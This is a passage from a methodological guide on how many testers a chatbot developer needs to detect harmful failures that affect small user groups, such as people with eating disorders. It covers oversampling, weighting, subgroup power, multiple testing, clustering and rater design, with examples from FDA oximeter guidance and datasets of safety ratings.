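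| Division of 400 testers | With an eating disorder | Others | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 8 | 392 | 1.00 | 400 |
| Enough to detect a 10% failure | 29 | 371 | 1.04 | 384 |
| Compromise | 125 | 275 | 1.40 | 286 |
| Equal | 200 | 200 | 1.92 | 208 |

Raising the number of group members from eight to 29 increases the chance of seeing the failure from 57% to 95% and reduces the effective sample by only 4%. The compromise of 110 members makes sense if the company also wants a rough estimate of the group's failure rate, since that is enough to estimate a 10% rate to within about half its value. An equal split is hard to justify unless the company wants to compare the group with everyone else.

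The compromise is more useful when there are many groups of different sizes. Kalton and colleagues divide 5,000 households among eight provinces, each with between 2% and 33% of a country's population. A proportional division gives each of the smallest provinces 100 households, which is too few for a reliable estimate. An equal division gives each province 625 but has a design effect of 1.77. The compromise gives each of the smallest provinces 411, with a design effect of 1.22.

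### Weighting the results back to the population

An oversampled panel gives the wrong population failure rate if the company simply counts failures. Suppose it uses the equal split, and 20 of the 200 people with an eating disorder get harmful advice and none of the others do. The raw rate is 20 in 400, or 5%, which is 25 times the true rate of 0.2%.

To correct this, the company gives each tester a weight equal to the number of users that person represents. The 200 testers with an eating disorder represent 200,000 users, so each has a weight of 1,000. The other 200 represent 9.8 million, so each has a weight of 49,000. The 20 failures then represent 20 × 1,000 = 20,000 users out of 10 million, which is 0.2%.

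When weights are large, a single tester can change the estimate a lot. If one tester without an eating disorder also encountered a failure, the estimate would rise from 20,000 affected users to 69,000. The weights also depend on the group's assumed share of users. If the true share were 4% instead of the assumed 2%, the company would report half the real number of failures.

Kish's formula assumes that the measured quantity has the same average and spread in every group. That may be true of how long people's sessions last, but not of a failure that affects only one group. In the example, all the uncertainty comes from the people with an eating disorder, so testing more of them makes even the population estimate more precise. The standard error, or typical size of the sampling error, would be about 0.04 percentage points with the equal split and 0.22 with a random panel of 400. A developer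 may therefore be wrong to worry that oversampling will make its estimate of the overall failure rate less precise. Kalton and colleagues give a less extreme example, in which 5% of one region and 50% of another have some characteristic. The formula predicts a design effect of 1.36 there, but the true figure is 0.67.

### Quotas in two real panels

The DIVE dataset is an example of an equal split across many groups. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, built it to study how different people judge the harmfulness of AI-generated images. They crossed two genders, three age bands and five ethnic groups to get 30 intersections, and recruited 23 to 25 raters for each through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. After they removed careless raters, 637 remained, or about 21 per intersection. Each person rated roughly 50 of the 1,000 images, so the raters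 in each intersection together covered nearly the whole set.

A random panel of 637 would include only about three people from an intersection that made up 0.5% of the population. The equal split gave every intersection enough ratings to analyse. Of the 450 images in the bias category, simulated panels of five Black, five Latinx or five South Asian raters each flagged 24 to 28 that panels of other raters passed. Young Black raters agreed with each other noticeably more than with outsiders, but no combination of age and gender showed this pattern. For a similar task, a developer could probably keep the panel balanced on age and gender without filling every combination of the two.

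The quotas also left much of the panel's makeup uncontrolled. All the raters lived in the United States or Britain, spoke fluent English, had at least a technical or community college education and had agreed in advance to see harmful content. Requiring that agreement was necessary to protect them, but it probably excluded the people whom such images upset most. Some categories were also crude. Rastogi and colleagues put people whom Prolific lists as Middle Eastern in the East Asian group, so the panel could meet its East Asian quota with very few people of East Asian descent.

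Medical regulators also set quotas. A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and estimates blood oxygen by shining light through it, and some models are less accurate on dark skin. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes*, recommends testing at least 150 healthy adults. It divides the ten shades of the Monk Skin Tone scale into three groups and asks for at least 25% of participants in each, which means at least 38 people. At least half of the darkest group should also have very dark skin according to a colour meter, and each group should be at least 40% male and at least 40% female. The manufacturer should collect at least 3,000 pairs of readings, each comparing the device with a blood sample. The previous guidance (2013) recommended testing at least ten people, including at least two with dark skin, according to MedTech Dive.

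These quotas are based on the characteristic thought to cause the failure. The FDA says the skin-tone scale is not a proxy for race or ethnicity, and a panel chosen by race could easily include few people with very dark skin. A chatbot developer can do the same by recruiting people because they have an eating disorder, rather than because they are young women. But all the participants in the oximeter study are healthy, while many of the people who rely on the device are not. Poor circulation can also make readings inaccurate, and the FDA suggests testing for this with equipment that simulates a weak pulse. A failure that required both dark skin and a serious illness could still go undetected.

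The quotas are not in force. The FDA still labels the document a draft and its recommendations non-binding. Commenters asked the agency to justify the larger sample and to follow an international standard more closely (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders*). In October 2026, the FDA made finalising the guidance a second-tier priority for the 2027 fiscal year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). Voluntary quotas have had limited effect so far. A study of the FDA's clearance summaries for pulse oximeters, described in Sleep Review, found that only 25% of those since 2016 contained any term relating to race, ethnicity or skin colour, compared with 4.1% before the 2013 guidance.

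### Misreported membership

When a group is rare, even a good screening question can fill a panel mostly with people outside it. Out of every 1,000 people, the question in the two-phase example flagged 18 who had an eating disorder and 49 who did not. If the company skipped the interviews and invited the first 29 people who answered yes, only about eight would have one. The chance of seeing the failure would fall from 95% to about 55%, even though the company's records would show a full quota.

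Errors add up when a group is defined by several characteristics. If people report each of three characteristics correctly 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, they will report all three correctly only 86% of the time. Payment makes this worse, because some people will claim to belong to whatever group gets them into a paid study. The company can make cheating harder by asking about several conditions at once and not revealing which answer qualifies.

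Developers who use logs or purchased data to guess who belongs to a group face a similar problem. *Variables appended to ABS frames*, a study of demographic data attached to address lists, distinguishes between the nominal increase in group members from oversampling and the effective increase, which accounts for wrong data and unequal weights. In the newsletter example, if the company screens subscribers at 2.2 times the rate of other users, every 1,000 people it screens will include about 31 members instead of 20. But members who subscribe will be over-represented, and correcting for that with weights reduces the effective number to about 26.

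Misclassification also affects the weights. *Survey design and analysis considerations when utilizing misclassified sampling strata* examines surveys that oversample people based on a record that may be wrong. Suppose the company picks its 200 ordinary users from people whose records show no sign of an eating disorder, but one of them has one. The company should count her in the group when it analyses failures, but her weight is still 49,000, because she was one of few testers drawn from a very large pool. Changing it to 1,000 would make the results look tidier but undercount the many users like her whom the records also miss.

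### Privacy and the burden on recruits

To find 29 people with an eating disorder, the company has to ask a sensitive health question of more than 1,400 people who don't have one. It should delete the answers of people without the disorder once recruitment is over, and store the answers of those with it separately from their transcripts. Searching chat logs for signs of an eating disorder would be cheaper, but a targeted invitation would reveal to users that the company had drawn conclusions about their health from private conversations. The company can avoid this by showing the invitation to every user or by having a clinic or charity pass it on. But clinics may refuse. Kalton and Anderson report that many institutions don't allow researchers to contact their patients.

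Screening also spares people unnecessary work. The researchers who looked for gay and bisexual men screened first so that more than 8,000 straight men would not have to complete the whole survey. The few who qualify still have to do the full work, and for a small group this can be a heavy burden. If 300 people with an eating disorder are willing to take part and each release needs 29 new ones, the company will run out after ten releases. It could invite the same people again, but testers become less like ordinary users as they gain experience.

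The test can also harm the testers. If the chatbot has the failure the company is looking for, about three of the 29 will get advice that could make them ill. Rastogi and colleagues protected their raters by hiding each image until the rater chose to see it, letting people skip images or leave at any time, and pointing them to mental health resources. Hiding the harmful part is harder in a live conversation, because nobody knows in advance which answer will contain it. The company could have a clinician follow the sessions and speak to each tester afterwards, but this would raise the cost of a session above that of 20 screening questions.

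The panel should also exclude people who are acutely ill, even though the failure may hurt them most. Weighting can't make up for their absence, because there would be no results from them to weight.

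## How many testers it takes to show that one group fares worse

In the running example, only people with an eating disorder can encounter the harmful diet advice, so the company has no other group to compare them with. Comparison matters for failures that anyone can encounter. Suppose the chatbot sometimes refuses harmless questions about food, such as how long to boil an egg, and the company suspects that it refuses people with an eating disorder more often than other users. To show this, the company needs enough testers from both groups to make chance an unlikely explanation for the difference in refusal rates.

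Gan (2025), in *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research*, gives the standard formula for the number of testers needed on each side:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here *p₁* and *p₂* are the failure rates in the two groups. The value of *z₁* depends on the significance level, which is the risk of finding a gap when there is none. At the usual 5% level it is 1.96. The value of *z₂* depends on the power the company wants, and for 80% power it is 0.84. The terms in square brackets measure how much individual results vary.

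If the chatbot wrongly refuses 10% of people with an eating disorder and 1% of other users, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.0099) / 0.09², or 97 testers with an eating disorder and 97 without. The table shows how fast the number grows as the group's rate approaches 1%. The last column assumes the group makes up 2% of users.

| Group's failure rate | Group members for a 95% chance of seeing the failure once | Testers from each side to show a gap | People to screen to show a gap |
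|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 37 | 1,850 |
| 10% | 29 | 97 | 4,850 |
| 5% | 59 | 282 | 14,100 |
| 3% | 99 | 766 | 38,300 |
| 2% | 149 | 2,316 | 115,800 |

Detecting a 3% failure takes a little over three times as many group members as detecting a 10% failure. Showing that the group fares worse takes almost eight times as many at 3% as at 10%, because the gap shrinks from nine percentage points to two. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, note that halving a difference quadruples the sample needed to detect it. The sample grows somewhat less than that for failure rates, because lower rates also vary less.

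The formula slightly underestimates the number of testers needed when failures are rare. Gan advises using it only if each side is expected to produce at least five failures, and 97 other users with a 1% failure rate would produce about one. The alternative is an exact method such as Fisher's test, which calculates how often chance alone would split the failures so unevenly. In this example, Fisher's test has about 75% power with 97 testers on each side and needs about 110 on each side to get safely above 80%.

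The company can test fewer group members if it tests more other users, who are easy to find. Zarathu's *2 sided equality*, the documentation for a sample-size calculator, extends the formula to unequal groups. With five other users for every group member, showing a gap between 3% and 1% takes 610 group members instead of 766. But if a screening question costs one unit and a session 20, as before, the total cost rises from 68,940 to 103,700 units, because the company has to pay for 3,050 sessions with other users. Testing this many other users saves money only when the group is much rarer. For a group that makes up 0.15% of users, it would cut the cost by about 11%.

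### The rule of 16

Developers often want to compare groups and versions at the same time, to see whether an update makes things worse for one group in particular. Statisticians call the average change over all users the main effect. The interaction is the difference between one group's change and the other's.

Interactions have a reputation for being very hard to show. The statistician Andrew Gelman's blog post *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* compares them with main effects. Suppose *N* people take part in an experiment, half get each treatment, and half of each treatment group are women. The estimated main effect compares two groups of N/2 people, so its standard error is 2σ/√N if individual results have a standard deviation of σ. The estimated interaction is the difference between the treatment effects for women and men, each estimated by comparing two groups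 of N/4 people, so its standard error is 4σ/√N, twice as large.

Gelman then assumes that a typical interaction is half the size of the main effect. For example, if a treatment adds 25 points for women and 15 for men, the main effect is 20 and the interaction is 10. Because the interaction's standard error is also twice as large, the ratio of the effect to its standard error is a quarter of the main effect's. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so matching the main effect's ratio takes 4² = 16 times as many people. A study with 80% power for the main effect would have 10% power for this interaction.

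Medical statisticians reached similar results by simulation. *Subgroup analyses in randomized trials* (Brookes and colleagues, 2004) reported that a trial with 80% power to detect the overall effect had 29% power to detect an interaction of the same size, and needed four times as many patients to reach 80%. *Subgroup analyses in randomised controlled trials* (Brookes, Whitley and colleagues, 2001) reported that a trial needed at least 100 times as many patients for interactions smaller than a fifth of the overall effect.

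Many researchers run such studies anyway. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction* examined 159 studies from influential psychology journals and found that their median power to detect an interaction of typical size was 18%. According to Data Colada, a blog about research methods, researchers who have shown an effect in 100 people need at least 400 in a second study to show that the effect disappears under some other condition. If they keep the number per condition the same, their power falls from 80% to 51%.

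### When an update harms only a small group

Gelman's factor of 16 assumes two equal groups and a modest interaction. He notes in a later post that if the effect is 40 in one group and zero in the other, the interaction is twice the main effect, and detecting it takes no more people than detecting the main effect. An update that harms only a small group is a more extreme case, since the harm barely shows in the average.

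Suppose the company gives the old version to half of *N* random testers and the new version to the other half. The update raises the failure rate by *d* in a group with share *g* and changes nothing for anyone else. The average effect is then *gd*, with a standard error of 2σ/√N. The interaction is *d*, and because only *gN* testers belong to the group, its standard error is 2σ/√(N × g(1 − g)). Dividing each effect by its standard error gives the two test statistics:

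overall test: gd × √N / 2σ

interaction test: d × √(N × g(1 − g)) / 2σ

The second divided by the first is

√( (1 − g) / g )

The ratio is 1 for two equal groups, as in Gelman's case of 40 and zero. For a group of 2% it is √49, or 7, so showing the interaction takes only 1/49 of the sample needed to show the average effect.

The same algebra applies when the update harms everyone and the group only somewhat more. The interaction test then needs 1 / (R² × g(1 − g)) times as many testers as the overall test, where *R* is the interaction divided by the average effect.

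| Interaction compared with average effect | Sample needed, groups of 50% and 50% | Sample needed, groups of 2% and 98% |
|---|---|---|
| Half as large | 16 times | 204 times |
| Equal | 4 times | 51 times |
| Twice as large | the same | 13 times |
| Only the group is harmed | the same | 1/49 |

For small groups, then, the rule of 16 can greatly overestimate or underestimate the number of testers needed. *Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials* repeats a rule of thumb that a trial is generally large enough to detect an interaction twice the size of the overall effect. But if the group makes up only 2% of participants, the interaction would have to be about seven times the overall effect for the same trial to detect it.

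The ratio of 7 holds only if the update leaves other users unaffected, the panel mirrors the user population, and the company knows who belongs to the group. Results must also vary equally in every part of the panel, which is rarely true of failure rates. Brookes and colleagues found that interaction tests were generally robust, except when one subgroup's results varied more or less than the other's. If the update raises the group's rate of wrongful refusals from 1% to 10%, the results of group members on the new version have about nine times the variance of everyone else's. The ratio then drops from 7 to about 3.3.

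For 80% power, the interaction test still needs far fewer random testers than the overall test, about 9,700 compared with about 104,500. Those 9,700 would include 194 people with an eating disorder, 97 on each version, the same number the formula gave for comparing 10% with 1%. The company can skip the other 9,500 by recruiting 194 group members directly and assigning them to the two versions at random.

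If the company sticks to an ordinary A/B test of random users, it should at least record who belongs to the group, because the average result can hide harm to the group when everyone else benefits.

### A medical audit with too few patients per group

Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, show how quickly dividing a large dataset into groups leaves too few people in each. They built an audit for models that predict medical risks and tested it on artificial patients, so that they knew which gaps were real. The data covered 16 diseases, with 12,000 patients for each, and 15 ways of dividing the patients, such as by income, race or insurance. They also combined three pairs of these characteristics. They compared how often the model caught real cases and how often it raised false alarms in different groups, and used the larger of the two differences as the measure of disparity.

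The 78 groups had a median of 308 patients in the test data. Of these groups, 54 had fewer than 500 patients, and the smallest, uninsured Black patients, had 30. Roy and colleagues calculate that detecting a gap of five percentage points with 80% power takes roughly 8,000 patients per group, far more than any of the groups had.

Their power figures do not quite support the 8,000. They list 73% power at 8,000 patients and 88% at 12,000, so 80% would take closer to 10,000. This doesn't change the conclusion, but a second inconsistency might. They also list the smallest gap that each sample size can detect, which is 4.6 points for 1,000 patients. By that measure, about 850 patients would be enough to detect a five-point gap, yet they list only 15% power to detect such a gap with 1,000. The reason may be that one calculation counts all patients and the other only those who have the disease, since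 only they can show how often the model catches real cases. The power figures fit if about one patient in seven is counted.

A single target like 8,000 is of limited use because most of the gaps were much larger than five points. Roy and colleagues therefore also calculated a minimum detectable effect for each characteristic, which is the smallest gap the audit could reliably detect given the number of sick patients in the smallest group. Race had a larger gap than food security (27 points versus 19), but it was significant in only 11 of the 16 diseases, while food security was significant in all 16. The smallest racial group had about nine sick patients, compared with 123 for food security. Age had a gap of 11 points and was never significant. Its minimum detectable effect was 33 points, so the audit could not establish whether the model treated age groups equally.

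For 12 of the 15 characteristics, the observed gap was below the minimum detectable effect, yet seven of those 12 gaps were statistically significant in every disease. A test may therefore miss a gap below the minimum, but it will not always do so. The largest gaps, for the combined characteristics, went untested because Roy and colleagues had not planned tests for them. The data are artificial, so these gaps are not evidence about real patients, but a hospital's records or a chatbot panel would also have a shortage of people in small groups.

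### Reading "not significant" as "no difference"

Suppose the company compares its 29 testers with an eating disorder with 29 other users. The chatbot wrongly refuses three of the testers with an eating disorder and none of the others. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 24% of the time, by Fisher's test. The company could truthfully report "no significant difference between groups". But the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −3 to +26 percentage points, so the data are compatible with either no gap or a severe one.

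Even if the true rates were 10% and 1%, this comparison would have only about 5% power. Gan warns that calculating the power afterwards from the observed gap does not help, because it only restates the result. The company has to decide before the test how large a gap it wants to be able to show.

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), a paper on fairness in machine learning, shows this with a simulated gap of 15 percentage points. The standard test found the gap in about 9% of runs when the group had five relevant cases, and in about 95% when it had 120. If the test finds nothing and the sample is small, the paper recommends calling the group "unresolved" and collecting more data, combining similar groups or looking at other kinds of evidence, such as how the system makes its decisions. For example, a chatbot developer could read the refusals to see whether the chatbot was reacting to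 phrases that people with eating disorders use.

Small comparisons also exaggerate the gaps they find. With 29 people on each side and no failures among the other users, at least six group members (21%) must experience the failure for Fisher's test to give a significant result. That is more than twice the true rate of 10%. In Gelman's example, where the power is 10%, the significant estimates average more than three times the true effect. A company that learned of a gap this way would probably see a smaller one in its next test and might wrongly credit its fix for the improvement.

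Another common mistake is to test each group separately and compare which results are significant. Suppose an update makes refusals more common for everyone by the same amount. The increase is significant among 5,000 other users but not among 30 people with an eating disorder, and someone concludes that the update did not affect the smaller group. Brookes and colleagues simulated trials in which the treatment worked equally well in both subgroups. Separate tests wrongly suggested a difference in 7% to 66% of the trials, depending on the size of the overall effect and other features of the trial. An interaction test, which directly tests whether the effect differs between subgroups, did so in 5%, the false-positive rate it was designed to have.

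The choice of statistical test can also matter. In a simulation for *FairTree* (2026), a method for finding groups that a model serves badly, one test still had high power when the minority was only 20% of a sample of 500, while another had low power whatever the minority's share. The company should therefore try its planned analysis on simulated data before paying for a panel.

### Testing many groups at once

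Each test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no gap. If the company runs 20 independent tests, each comparing one group with everyone else, and none of the groups fares worse, it still has a 64% chance of at least one significant result. In *Overcoming the Resolution Limit*, ten of the simulated groups had no gap, and the test flagged at least one of them in six of ten runs.

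The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 20 groups, each test has to meet a level of 0.25%, so showing a gap between 10% and 1% takes 185 testers from each group instead of 97. With five groups, it takes 145.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which Roy and colleagues used, is less strict. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the groups it flags. The developer ranks the groups from smallest to largest p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. With 20 groups, the limit is 0.25% for the smallest p-value, 0.5% for the second smallest, 0.75% for the third, and so on. The developer finds the last group on the list whose p-value is below its limit, then flags that group and all those ranked before it. If the three smallest p-values are 0.1%, 0.4% and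 3%, and none of the others is below its limit, the procedure flags two groups and Bonferroni flags only one.

If the company adds 19 other groups to its list and corrects for testing all 20, it needs nearly twice as many people with an eating disorder to show that they fare worse. A company that didn't want to find a gap could therefore test dozens of groups, apply a strict correction and announce that no gap was significant. Brookes and colleagues recommend limiting subgroup analyses as far as possible to those researchers propose before collecting data, and clearly identifying any they add later. The company can likewise choose a short list of groups before testing, and treat a gap in any other group as a reason to recruit a new panel.

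The statistical correction for comparing many groups matters only when testing whether one group fares worse than another. A single transcript in which the chatbot tells a tester recovering from anorexia to skip dinner is still enough to start an investigation, however many groups are being compared.

### Testing a group against a fixed ceiling

For many failures, the company can skip the comparison with other users and test whether the group's failure rate is above a ceiling set in advance, such as 1%. If refusing 10% of people with an eating disorder is unacceptable, it is still unacceptable when the chatbot refuses 10% of everyone else too.

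Showing that a group's failure rate is above a fixed level, such as 1%, takes far fewer people than comparing the group with other users. If the group's true rate is 10%, testing 29 members gives 80% power to show that it is above 1%. Two failures are enough, because a group with a 1% rate would produce two or more among 29 people only 3.4% of the time. The same 29 people have a 95% chance of revealing the failure at least once, but comparing them with 29 other users gives only 5% power. If the true rate is 3%, showing that it is above 1% takes about 262 group members and six failures, while a comparison takes 766 people in each group.

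Published tables show that testing against a fixed limit also takes fewer people when events are more common. *Determining sample size for progression criteria for pragmatic pilot RCTs* calculates that 78 people are enough to distinguish a rate of 20% from a fixed limit of 10%. According to MRC CBU's *Sample sizes required per group for 80 power*, telling apart two groups with those rates takes 201 people in each. Part of the difference is because the test against the limit is one-sided, meaning it looks only for rates that are too high. A one-sided comparison of two groups would still take about 155 people in each. The rest is because the limit is a fixed number, whereas the company has to estimate other users' failure rate from a sample.

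Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, object to fixed thresholds because auditors usually compare them with a raw estimate and treat a group of ten like a group of 10,000. They applied a threshold of ten percentage points to the predictions of a model trained on criminal records, dividing the data at random 20 times. One small group's gap was above the threshold in about half of the divisions and below it in the rest. In another dataset, a large group's gap was below the threshold but too consistent to be chance. Their objection is a good reason not to stop a release merely because one of 20 testers met a failure, which puts the raw estimate of 5% above a threshold of 1%. It does not apply to a test that accounts for group size, such as the rule of two failures among 29 testers.

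A ceiling misses some unfairness. If the chatbot refuses 0.9% of people with an eating disorder and 0.1% of other users, both rates are under a 1% ceiling, even though it refuses the first group nine times as often. A company that has promised equal treatment, or has a legal duty to provide it, needs to compare the two rates. So does an engineer looking for the cause, since a 10% refusal rate in the group could come from the way its members write or from a fault that affects everyone.

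The number of testers also depends on whether the test must show that the group's failure rate is above the 1% ceiling or below it. Failing to show that a rate is above 1% does not show that it is below 1%. With 29 testers and one failure, the company has not shown that the group's rate breaches the ceiling, but the true rate could easily be 10%. To show that the rate is below 1%, the company would need 299 group members without a single failure, by the calculation for clean tests. For a severe harm, a regulator would probably want the company to show that the rate is below 1%. An internal test to decide which failures to fix first can instead check whether the rate is above 1%, which takes fewer testers.

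### Accepting more false alarms

Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 20% risk of missing a real gap. Gan observes that this puts more weight on avoiding false alarms, and that researchers sometimes loosen the significance level when a miss would be worse. For example, they often use a 10% level to test whether studies disagree when combining their results.

When a chatbot could make people ill, missing a real gap between groups is usually worse than raising a false alarm. The company could reverse the usual settings and accept a 20% risk of a false alarm in return for a 5% risk of a miss. It would then need 106 testers from each group to show a gap between 10% and 1%, only nine more than usual.

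Whether this is worthwhile depends on how common real gaps are and how bad each kind of error is. Suppose the company makes 1,000 such comparisons, and 100 of them involve a real gap. The usual settings would produce 45 false alarms and 20 misses. The reversed settings would produce 180 false alarms and five misses. The reversed settings therefore give 135 more false alarms and 15 fewer misses, which is worthwhile if a miss is more than nine times as bad as a false alarm. That seems likely for harmful diet advice but not for a slightly clumsy answer.

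The main argument against looser settings is that people stop taking frequent alarms seriously. Roy and colleagues give the example of sepsis warnings in hospitals, where too many false alarms can lead staff to ignore real ones. They also tested a monitor that watches for gaps widening after a model's release. Moving from the loosest alarm threshold to the strictest cut false alarms from 59 to 11. But the monitor then caught 38 of 48 real changes instead of 41, and it took longer to catch them, with the average delay rising from about 1,800 patients to 3,400. They don't recommend a particular threshold, because the right one depends on how harmful delays and false alarms are.

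False alarms can also do harm if developers act on them immediately. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* warns that training a model to remove gaps that are only noise makes its predictions worse, and that a looser significance level protects smaller groups but increases this risk.

Both problems are smaller if an alarm leads to a second test instead of a change to the model. If the company followed every alarm with a new panel, using a 5% significance level and 95% power, each new panel would need 161 testers from each side. About nine of the 180 false alarms would remain, and the company would miss about ten of the 100 real gaps. Both numbers are lower than with the usual settings, but this approach needs about 55% more testers on average, and finding them is difficult. If only 300 people with an eating disorder are willing to take part, a first panel of 106 and a second of 161 would use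 up almost all of them on one question about one release.

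## Dividing the budget among testers, tasks and repeated ratings

People with an eating disorder are hard to recruit, so the example company may want to ask each of the 29 it has found to do ten sessions. The resulting 290 sessions would not be independent tests. A tester whose way of writing triggers the harmful diet advice will probably get it again in her next session, and a tester who gets good answers will probably keep getting them.

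Clustering of this kind has its own design effect. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, gives the formula for animals that live in groups such as herds:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

For the chatbot, *m* is the number of sessions per person and *ρ* is the within-person correlation. The correlation is 0 if two sessions by the same person are no more alike than sessions by different people, and 1 if each person's sessions all turn out the same way. With ten sessions per person and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 290 sessions give about as much information as 53 independent ones.

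The last column of the table applies the upper bound for a clean test to the effective number of sessions. The result is approximate because the design effect describes the precision of an estimate.

| Within-person correlation | Design effect | Effective sessions out of 290 | Upper bound on the failure rate if nobody meets a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 290 | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 153 | 1.9% |
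| 0.5 | 5.5 | 53 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 10.0 | 29 | 9.8% |

A company that counted all 290 sessions as independent could announce a bound of 1% when the right figure might be close to 10%. A test with no failures can't show which row applies, because the correlation can't be estimated when every session has the same outcome.

Giving each tester more sessions soon stops helping, because the effective number of sessions can't exceed the number of testers divided by the correlation *ρ*. With 29 testers and a correlation of 0.5, that limit is 58. The effective number is lower still when some testers do more sessions than others. By Stevenson's formula for clusters of different sizes, if half the testers did four sessions and the other half did 16, the total would count as only about 40 independent sessions.

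### Failures that depend on the person or on the task

The correlation depends on what causes the failure. Suppose 10% of people with an eating disorder trigger the failure whatever they ask, because of how they write. Then 29 testers from this group have a 95% chance of revealing it, whether they do one session each or ten, and only adding testers would raise that chance. If the failure instead appears whenever anyone in the group asks about one particular topic out of ten, one tester who spends a session on each topic is certain to find it, while 29 testers who all ask about the same randomly chosen topic have a 10% chance.

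Most failures probably fall between these extremes. In medicine and education, where the clusters are usually groups of people, correlations within clusters tend to be low. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most of them between 0 and 0.20. Two sessions by one person are likely to be more alike than the results of two students in the same seminar, but not always by much. *Power Contours* (Baker, Vilidaite and colleagues, 2020) reanalysed eight psychology and neuroscience datasets, and in all of them results varied more between one person's trials than between people.

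One of the datasets came from a card game in which 504 people each made 100 choices between good and bad decks. Going from five choices per person to 40 cut the number of people needed from 400 to 200, but going from 40 to 100 reduced it little further. The published figures imply a within-person correlation of about 0.09. The players also learned during the game. They favoured the bad decks for roughly the first 20 choices and the good ones for the last 40, so their early and late choices measured different things. Chatbot testers may likewise learn which phrasings get useful answers, and a chatbot that remembers past conversations may learn about the testers.

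Ratings also cluster by task, so the company should give its testers different questions, which costs nothing extra. Benchmarks have the same problem when several questions are about the same passage, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors to account for it.

The simplest safe analysis calculates one failure rate per tester and treats those 29 rates as the data. Software can instead correct the standard errors for clustering, but the correction is unreliable when there are few clusters. *GYROval* (2026) cites a usual minimum of about 50 clusters, and reports that with 11 to 20, tests meant to have a 5% false alarm rate have a rate of 8% to 12%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that standard confidence intervals failed on small clustered evaluations and that a Bayesian model built for clustered data did better.

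### More items or more raters

Someone also has to judge the transcripts. If each of *N* items gets *K* raters, the developer pays for N × K ratings, so on a fixed budget a larger *K* means a smaller *N*. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) compare the choice to reviewing a restaurant by having 1,000 people each try one meal or having 20 people each try the same 50 meals.

Most AI evaluations use one to five raters per item. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) tested this practice by simulating pairs of models, one slightly worse than the other, using ratings of toxic comments, chatbot safety, offensive language and job-related tweets. They looked for the design that could reliably tell the two models apart with the fewest total ratings. For every dataset, 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough on at least one measure of performance, and the design needing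 the fewest ratings almost always had more than ten raters per item.

The best split depended on the measure. If the developer only wants to know how often a model matches the majority vote, adding items generally helps more than adding raters. Extra raters are more useful when the measure reflects the whole spread of opinion. This may explain why *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) gave the opposite advice. It found that rating each document once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. But it had only three ratings per document, so it could not test the effect of ten.

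For small groups, the spread of ratings matters more than the majority rating, because a group that makes up 2% of raters will almost never change a majority vote. But adding random raters barely helps. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) collected ten people's preferences on each of 2,262 everyday dilemmas, which is more than is usual in the field. Even with ten raters per item, if they were chosen at random, 82% of items would have no rater from a group that makes up 2% of the rater pool.

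Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, measured the effect of group size with 150 simulated raters. Their method estimates how careful each rater is and infers a separate correct answer for each group. When the minority made up 30% of raters, five ratings per item were enough to recover its opinions with 92% accuracy. When it made up 10%, it took more than 15. Five ratings at 30% and 15 at 10% both average 1.5 minority ratings per item, so accuracy depends on how many ratings come from the group. Reaching that average for a 2% group would take 75 randomly chosen raters per item, or two recruited from the group.

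A large pool of raters doesn't help if only a few of them rate each item. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, examined a dataset with 17,280 raters but only five per comment. On many comments, no way of dividing those five into groups could account for their disagreement. They suspect that the group responsible was missing from the five. Pooling comments can also hide a group difference. If women find one comment more toxic than men do and another less toxic, the two gaps can cancel out. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos estimate that about 20 raters per comment are typically enough to trace disagreement to groups. Their groups were broad ones such as gender and race, so the estimate would not apply to a 2% group in a random panel.

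### When the same raters judge everything

Few datasets have enough ratings per item to study these questions. The best known is DICES (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023, *DICES Dataset*), built from conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. In one part, 123 people in the United States each judged the same 350 conversations. In the other, 173 people in the United States and India judged 990 conversations, each of which received 60 to 70 ratings.

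Aroyo and colleagues wanted equal numbers of raters in 12 combinations of age and ethnicity. After they removed 19 careless raters from the first part, 104 remained: 25 White, 23 Black, 22 Latine, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial. That is fewer than nine per combination on average. For DIVE, Rastogi and colleagues recruited 23 to 25 per combination. The 13 multiracial raters supplied 4,550 ratings, but if the correlation between one person's ratings were 0.1, those would carry no more information than 130 independent ratings.

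Adding raters of the same kind also can't replace expertise. The crowd's majority and an in-house safety expert disagreed on 34% of the 350 conversations, and on 30% the expert rated the conversation unsafe and the crowd rated it safe. The crowd may have missed dangers, or the expert may have applied stricter rules.

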